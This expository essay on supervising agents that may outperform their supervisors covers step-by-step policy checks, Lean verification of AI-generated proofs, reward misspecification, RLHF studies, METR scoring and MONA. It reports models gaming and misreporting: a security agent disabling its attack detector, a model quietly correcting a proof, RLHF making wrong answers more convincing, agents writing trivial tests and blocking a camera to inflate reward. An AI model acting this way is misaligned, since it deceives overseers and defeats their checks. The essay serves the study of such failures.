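A supervisor who can judge individual actions may be able to verify a policy without running it. By the policy improvement theorem, if each of the agent's actions is at least as good as the supervisor's own, assuming the supervisor takes over afterwards, then the agent's whole policy is at least as good as the supervisor's. The supervisor doesn't have to consider how the agent's actions work together.

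The check can also reject policies that are better. Three of the seven alternatives in the running example exceed the supervisor everywhere, but only "left, down, jump" passes. The other two include "on" or "right", which are good only because of what the agent does later, and the check ignores later actions.

To accept these actions, the supervisor has to see the result or know how the agent will continue, but they don't have to understand the whole route at once. If the agent supplies a claimed value for every state along with its policy, the supervisor can check each claim against the reward and the claimed value of the next state.

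| State | Agent's action | Claimed value | Reward plus discounted next claim | Supervisor's own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | jump | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | on | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 2 |
| 0 | right | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 4 |

If no claim is higher than the figure in the next column, the policy is worth at least what the agent claims, by the same step-by-step argument that proves the improvement theorem. Every claim here is also higher than the supervisor's value, so the agent's policy exceeds the supervisor's in every state. An agent that claimed 20 for state 0 would fail the check. The supervisor needs to know which action the agent takes in each state and what that action immediately leads to, but doesn't need to understand why the long route is a good idea.

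Supervisors still have to get the immediate facts right. A supervisor who is sure that jumping earns nothing will reject the first row of the table, and therefore all the other rows.

Nobody can check every state in a game like Go, but a supervisor could check a random sample of the states the agent reaches in its own episodes, with later states less likely to be sampled in proportion to the discount. If the supervisor compares the agent's actions with their own in 300 such states and finds none of the agent's worse, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the agent's actions are worse. If no single worse action lowers the expected return by more than 4 and the discount is 0.9, the performance difference lemma limits the total loss to 0.01 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 0.4. This assumes that the supervisor judged all 300 actions correctly, which is doubtful when the agent is the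 better player.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

In mathematics, a computer can do this step-by-step checking. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It works the same way whether a person or an AI system found the proof, and nobody has to understand why the proof works. Someone still has to read the theorem, including its definitions, to know what Lean has accepted.

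OpenAI tried this kind of verification on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced the results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to come. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

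The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

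Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that only about 42 per cent of the proofs had one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

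A Lean proof can be correct even if the written proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model corrected the mistake without mentioning it. Lean accepted the result, which showed that the theorem was true but not that the original argument was sound.

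Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, which OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. At one point the written paper claims an estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. The researchers say the Lean code provides no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim the proof is wrong.

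They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever finish). This result is about all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one theorem with its translation. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen accepts that the Lean code probably contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

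The mismatch does little harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its intermediate results.

Proving the wrong theorem is a more serious problem. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of physicists first withheld the 1,147-page proof and later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he describes the committee's assessments of this part of the work as mainly a check that the Lean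 code matches the claims in ordinary language. That check is necessary, but code that accurately expresses the wrong claim would also pass it.

Even a correct proof of the right theorem verifies only one of the model's outputs. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds. To measure that, a tester also needs the failures, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. A correct proof also doesn't show where the ideas came from. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

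A proof can also certify a policy directly if the task has exact rules. The claimed values in the table above amount to a short proof that the agent beats its supervisor, and a computer could check a much longer proof of the same kind. For a robot or a medical treatment, the proof would apply to a model of the world, and someone would still have to test whether that model was accurate.

### Approving an action because it worked before

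Most decisions have no exact rules and come with no proof. Supervisors often approve of an action simply because similar actions have turned out well. In the comments on one of his posts about designing rewards, Christiano discussed whether this is safe with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment.

Dai asked why a supervisor shouldn't give a low rating to any action whose reasons they can't follow. This would limit the agent to what the supervisor could judge, but better assistants could raise the limit later. Christiano replied that some actions may work well in practice although it is very hard to discover why, and he suspected that intelligent human behaviour depends a good deal on such actions. A supervisor who demands reasons will never let the agent take them. Assistants might eventually explain one of these actions, but by then a more capable agent would know of others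 that the assistants couldn't explain.

The agent could try to explain itself, but Christiano saw two difficulties. A supervisor sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which requires something like debate. The agent may also have learned from complicated patterns in its training data that no explanation would fully convey.

Dai then suggested that the supervisor could approve the action after seeing from the record that it had worked, without knowing why. By "understand", he meant only that the supervisor could see that the action was good. Christiano objected that if the supervisor accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" as a justification, the agent may once again know something the supervisor doesn't, such as why a result that looked good wasn't.

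His example was an agent that protects a computer network. The supervisor rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent therefore looks for actions that lead the supervisor to conclude that there was no attack. One way to do this is to disable whatever would detect an attack, which makes the agent's record look perfect.

Dai answered that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Somebody with an unreliable attack detector might try many defences, happen to find one that fools the detector, and use it more and more because it seems to work. Christiano had argued that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves know why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. But he also accepted that a supervisor can't do without reasoning such as "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". A supervisor who reasons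 this way faces the danger even when rating actions before seeing their results, but if the supervisor avoids such reasoning, the agent falls behind agents that other people train by rewarding outcomes.

Dai is right that the risk isn't unique to AI, but a stronger search makes it much greater. Suppose 100 possible defences stop 95 per cent of attacks and ten others disable the alarm. A person who tries defences at random and keeps the first one that leaves a good record will disable the alarm about one time in eleven. An agent that searches all of them for the cleanest record will disable it every time, because even the best real defence lets some attacks through. Running more episodes wouldn't reveal the problem, since the alarm would stay silent in those too, but the supervisor could stage a few harmless attacks and see whether the alarm went off.

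Results can justify approval even when the supervisor doesn't understand the agent's reasons, but only under certain conditions. The measurement must include everything the supervisor cares about that is large enough to change the decision. The agent must have no way to improve the measurement except by doing the task better. The test must resemble the situations where the agent will act and last long enough for slow or rare harms to appear. If the agent or its trainer chose the action by searching through earlier results, the supervisor also needs new results that played no part in the choice.

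A match of Go comes close to meeting all of these conditions, because the rules define winning and the players can't change the score. Network security does not come close, because some of the worst attacks go unnoticed. In the running example, a supervisor who cares only about coins and counts them after each jump can approve of jumping without knowing how the agent gets across.

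## When test results mislead the supervisor

Counting coins by hand is slow, so suppose the supervisor in the running example installs a sensor to do it. The sensor is faulty and reports ten coins after every jump, so the agent trains on a reward of 10. The true reward for jumping is −5, because there are no coins on the far side and each landing does damage.

As with the faulty counter, the theorems about policy improvement and value iteration still hold. The agent learns to play "right, on, jump", and this policy's measured value from state 0 is still 8.1. Its true value is 0.81 × (−5) = −4.05, compared with 4 for the supervisor's policy. The table shows value iteration starting from the supervisor's values, with each policy's value averaged over the three states.

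| Sweep | Policy | Measured average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left, down, stop | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | left, down, jump | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | left, on, jump | 7.7 | −1.8 |
| 3 | right, on, jump | 9.0 | −4.5 |

Each sweep raises the policy's score as measured by the sensor but makes the policy worse. An outcome test using the same sensor would show all three apparent improvements, and a longer test would only make the supervisor more confident in them.

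The supervisor could have found the fault by visiting the room once after a jump, without understanding the policy. Some faults don't matter. For example, a sensor that reported ten coins when there were six would still lead the agent to the best policy.

### Rewards for getting closer

A reward can also mislead when every sensor works. Designers often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out in a task with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal state, then returns to the common state. The true rewards for the common, intermediate and goal states are 0, −1 and M, where M is large. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds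 with a small probability ε. The task never ends, and performance is the average reward per step.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. A round trip now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst result possible in this task.

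To make this general, Marklund and colleagues consider any mistaken reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V that a state has under the best policy:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

β, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the designer has confused the two, while the constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point. However small β is, the policy that maximises r̂ earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but the researchers expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't return often to the states with high rewards and can easily stay in states that are valuable only for what they lead to.

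Rewards learned from people's choices are especially prone to this confusion. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a treasure. If two clips both end before the robot gets there, a person will probably prefer the one in which it moves towards the treasure. The usual learning formula, which Christiano and colleagues used for the backflipping robot, assumes that people compare only the rewards inside the clips, so it treats being near the treasure as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by future prospects, the reward learned from unlimited data is V plus a constant. With this reward, the agent in the three-state task with ε at 1/100 gets stuck for any M above about 1.01.

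The same habit helped the agent that learned to pass cars in Enduro but hurt one in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which the agent's learned reward rose as it climbed, and the agent then stayed on the top rung.

Ratings that include expected future success do no harm if the agent simply takes the top-rated action. But if the learning algorithm adds the ratings up over time, it counts the same expected success again at every step. Van Roy describes a method that avoids this by assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and by learning the rewards and the values separately.

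Anyone who watches the agent on the ladder and knows why the ladder matters will see the mistake at once. The mistake would be harder to see in another case Marklund and colleagues imagine, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a minute or so and gradually extend the time. If the learned reward favours each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. Every session would score as a success. To find the problem, somebody would have to know what the exercise was for and check whether the patients were getting better.

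### Judges who approve of wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements, as with the backflipping robot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program, which was correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward networks, one trained on judgements of this kind of answer and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest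 tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple inputs.

People then judged the model's work from before and after training, on 250 items per task. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of reading judged the answers to the questions. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could run the code and had ten minutes for each program.

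| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The reviewers of programs spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges had not become careless. But the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a reviewer thought of. One of these passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the program the model had written for the same problem before training passed 58.3 per cent. In a comparison run that rewarded true correctness,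 the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had hardly any chance of learning to answer the questions correctly. The training software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment more than 85 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the answer. The reward networks were never given the passage. When the researchers repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

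The critics then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward network, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. Some other difference between the two experiments must therefore have contributed to the original effect, although the critics attribute all of it to the missing text.

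In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's group said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward network because people with little time can't check a long article either. They added that cutting long texts is common in training software. Their paper doesn't mention either choice and presents the training as standard practice.

The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and they retrained a model on only one of the three combinations of task and reward. Their criticism weakens the result for programs less than the results for questions. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect for programs. Together, the two studies suggest that when a reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, training makes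 the false ones more persuasive. They don't establish how often this happens when the reward is based on better information.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has misled people in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions a likely example, a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs.

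In Wen and colleagues' tasks, the knowledge needed to expose the wrong answers existed. Readers without a time limit had agreed on the correct answers, and the full sets of tests were available. The judges could have understood this knowledge, but they didn't have time to get it for themselves.

### What counts as a success

Sometimes people agree on what happened in a test but not on how to score it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated.

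A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, gets a passing score on another 40 by cheating and fails the remaining 20. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. Discarding them assumes that the model would have solved the same share of those tasks without cheating, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution.

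Someone who wants the tasks done should count cheating as failure. The other figures may still be evidence of ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. But to apply any of these rules, the tester has to know which runs involved cheating. A passing score doesn't show that, so somebody has to read what the model did and recognise the cheating.

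### Failures that the test never reaches

A test that measures the right thing and scores it properly can still miss a rare failure. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 clean trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

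How much this matters depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose a jump in the running example usually earns 10, but one jump in 1,000 brings down the building, for a reward of −20,000. The average reward for jumping is then about −10, far worse than the 1 from stopping. A test of 251 jumps, the number calculated earlier for a different purpose, would miss the danger about 78 per cent of the time. An engineer might find it by inspecting the floor, without any jumps.

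The limit of 3/n holds only if the test draws its situations from the same source as real use. An opponent can choose the situations instead. In work published in 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat it. It usually got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

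In a 2024 follow-up study, Tseng and colleagues tried three defences. They tested a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-made examples of the attack, put a program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built one with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to avoid particular examples without learning the general rule.

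KataGo was still stronger than its human opponents in the games they played. But a supervisor who concluded from thousands of such games that it would beat any amateur would have been wrong. Understanding how the network evaluates a ring of stones could have revealed the weakness. The attacking program found it by trial and error, so a search for failures can sometimes take the place of understanding. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a better attacker may still succeed.

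Other failures appear only after the test has ended. Testers often measure an early sign in place of an outcome that they can't wait for, which is safe only if improving the sign also improves the outcome. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial published in 1991 found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

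The way the return is defined can also hide late harm. Discounting shrinks distant harm as it does distant reward, and harm that arrives after the episode ends doesn't lower the return at all. Running more episodes won't correct this, so the supervisor has to either predict the harm from some knowledge of how the action works or wait for it to appear.

### Rewarding only what the supervisor can foresee

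Because results can mislead in many ways, the supervisor could reward an action only if they can foresee that it will help. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, their one-step method, to do this. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks where they could calculate both the measured score and the true one.

In the first task, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the first model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the first model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

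With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that made the programming easy. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged, passed all ten tests, and was eight characters shorter than the correct one, which avoided a penalty of 0.016. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a fixed answer. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests.

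The MONA agent had the same rewards, but its test-writing earned no credit for making the program easier to write. Its measured score was lower than the other agent's, but its programs did better on the separate tests. A supervisor who compared the agents by measured score would have chosen the wrong one, and reading a few of the tests would have been enough to show why.

The second task took place on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The supervisor wanted one box in the hole. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, but the agent could push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. The measured reward was 1 for each box, but the true reward was 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

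| Behaviour | Measured return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box into the hole | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera, then push in both | 2 | 0 |

Each step also carried a penalty of 0.01, which the table leaves out. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent learned to push in one box. When the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, it learned to stop. However, the approval in these experiments was very good because the researchers calculated it from a policy that was already optimal by the true reward. When they added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent behaved as intended less consistently. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate planning distance still got good results without blocking the camera.

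The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with made-up loan applications, which the agent first summarised and then decided on from the summary. The "correct" decisions in the data matched the applicant's nationality every time and their finances only 70 per cent of the time, but the supervisor wanted the agent to ignore nationality. The reward was 1 for matching the "correct" decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by using nationality, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. The researchers then based the approval on the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned by finishing the task. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but its summaries again made the decisions depend on nationality.

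MONA also doesn't prevent one-step tricks. In the faulty-sensor example, an agent that trains on the immediate reading plus the supervisor's values will jump in state 2, because it gets the false 10 immediately. It still goes left from state 0, where it truly earns 4 instead of −4.05.

If the sensor is accurate, the same caution leaves the supervisor 4.1 worse off, with 4 from going left instead of the best policy's 8.1. Suppose the supervisor thinks the sensor is faulty with probability q. From state 0, ordinary reinforcement learning is then worth 8.1(1 − q) − 4.05q on average, which exceeds 4 only if q is below about 34 per cent. Supervisors face the same kind of choice in general, where caution means giving up strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for agents whose bad strategies a supervisor might not recognise. They did not recommend it for the systems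 of 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

### What the supervisor has to know

Approval works only if the agent can't find actions that the supervisor wrongly approves of. Christiano calls the challenge of ensuring this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes the problem for a supervisor who is more intelligent than the agent. Even that supervisor may not have thought of everything the agent considered when choosing its action.

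Arbital's condition for success is that the supervisor's rating must be an efficient estimate of the action's true value, relative to the agent. Roughly, for every action the agent could take,

E[rating | what the agent knows] = E[true value | what the agent knows]

where E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. If this holds, the action with the highest expected rating is also the one with the highest expected value. The supervisor may still make mistakes, as long as the agent can't predict them.

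The supervisor therefore doesn't have to know everything the agent knows. In the running example, the agent may know exactly how to land after a jump, but the supervisor doesn't need to. But if the agent knows that the sensor reads 10 when the true reward is −5, and the supervisor doesn't, the agent can predict an error of 15 in the supervisor's rating. Even if nothing in the agent represents the sensor's fault as a fault, the policy exploits it after enough jumps, because training on the readings reinforces whatever scores well.

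Sometimes the agent can give the supervisor the missing information. In an example from Arbital, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and shows only part of its solution. The supervisor can solve such puzzles too, but if this one has many solutions, theirs will probably differ from the agent's, and they can't tell whether the part they see belongs to any complete solution. If the agent shows the rest, the supervisor can check it in a minute.

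Other claims have no such proof. Suppose the supervisor asks for an original drawing, and the agent copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needed only one picture to make the copy, but the supervisor would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure it was original. Showing the source would prove that the drawing was a copy, but an honest agent has no equally short proof that its drawing is original. A comment on the Arbital entry describes the problem in such cases as getting the agent to produce the arguments against its own action.

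The supervisor could instead examine how the agent arrived at the drawing. Arbital points out that this requires the supervisor to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and would prefer a method that assumes less. A critic or a debate opponent might raise the missing objection, if it knows about the copied picture. The supervisor could also reward the agent itself for useful information, but the same comment mentions that an agent that chooses its own actions will then choose ones that give it more to reveal. If the reward is for admitting flaws, the agent can get more of it by drawing a flawed picture.
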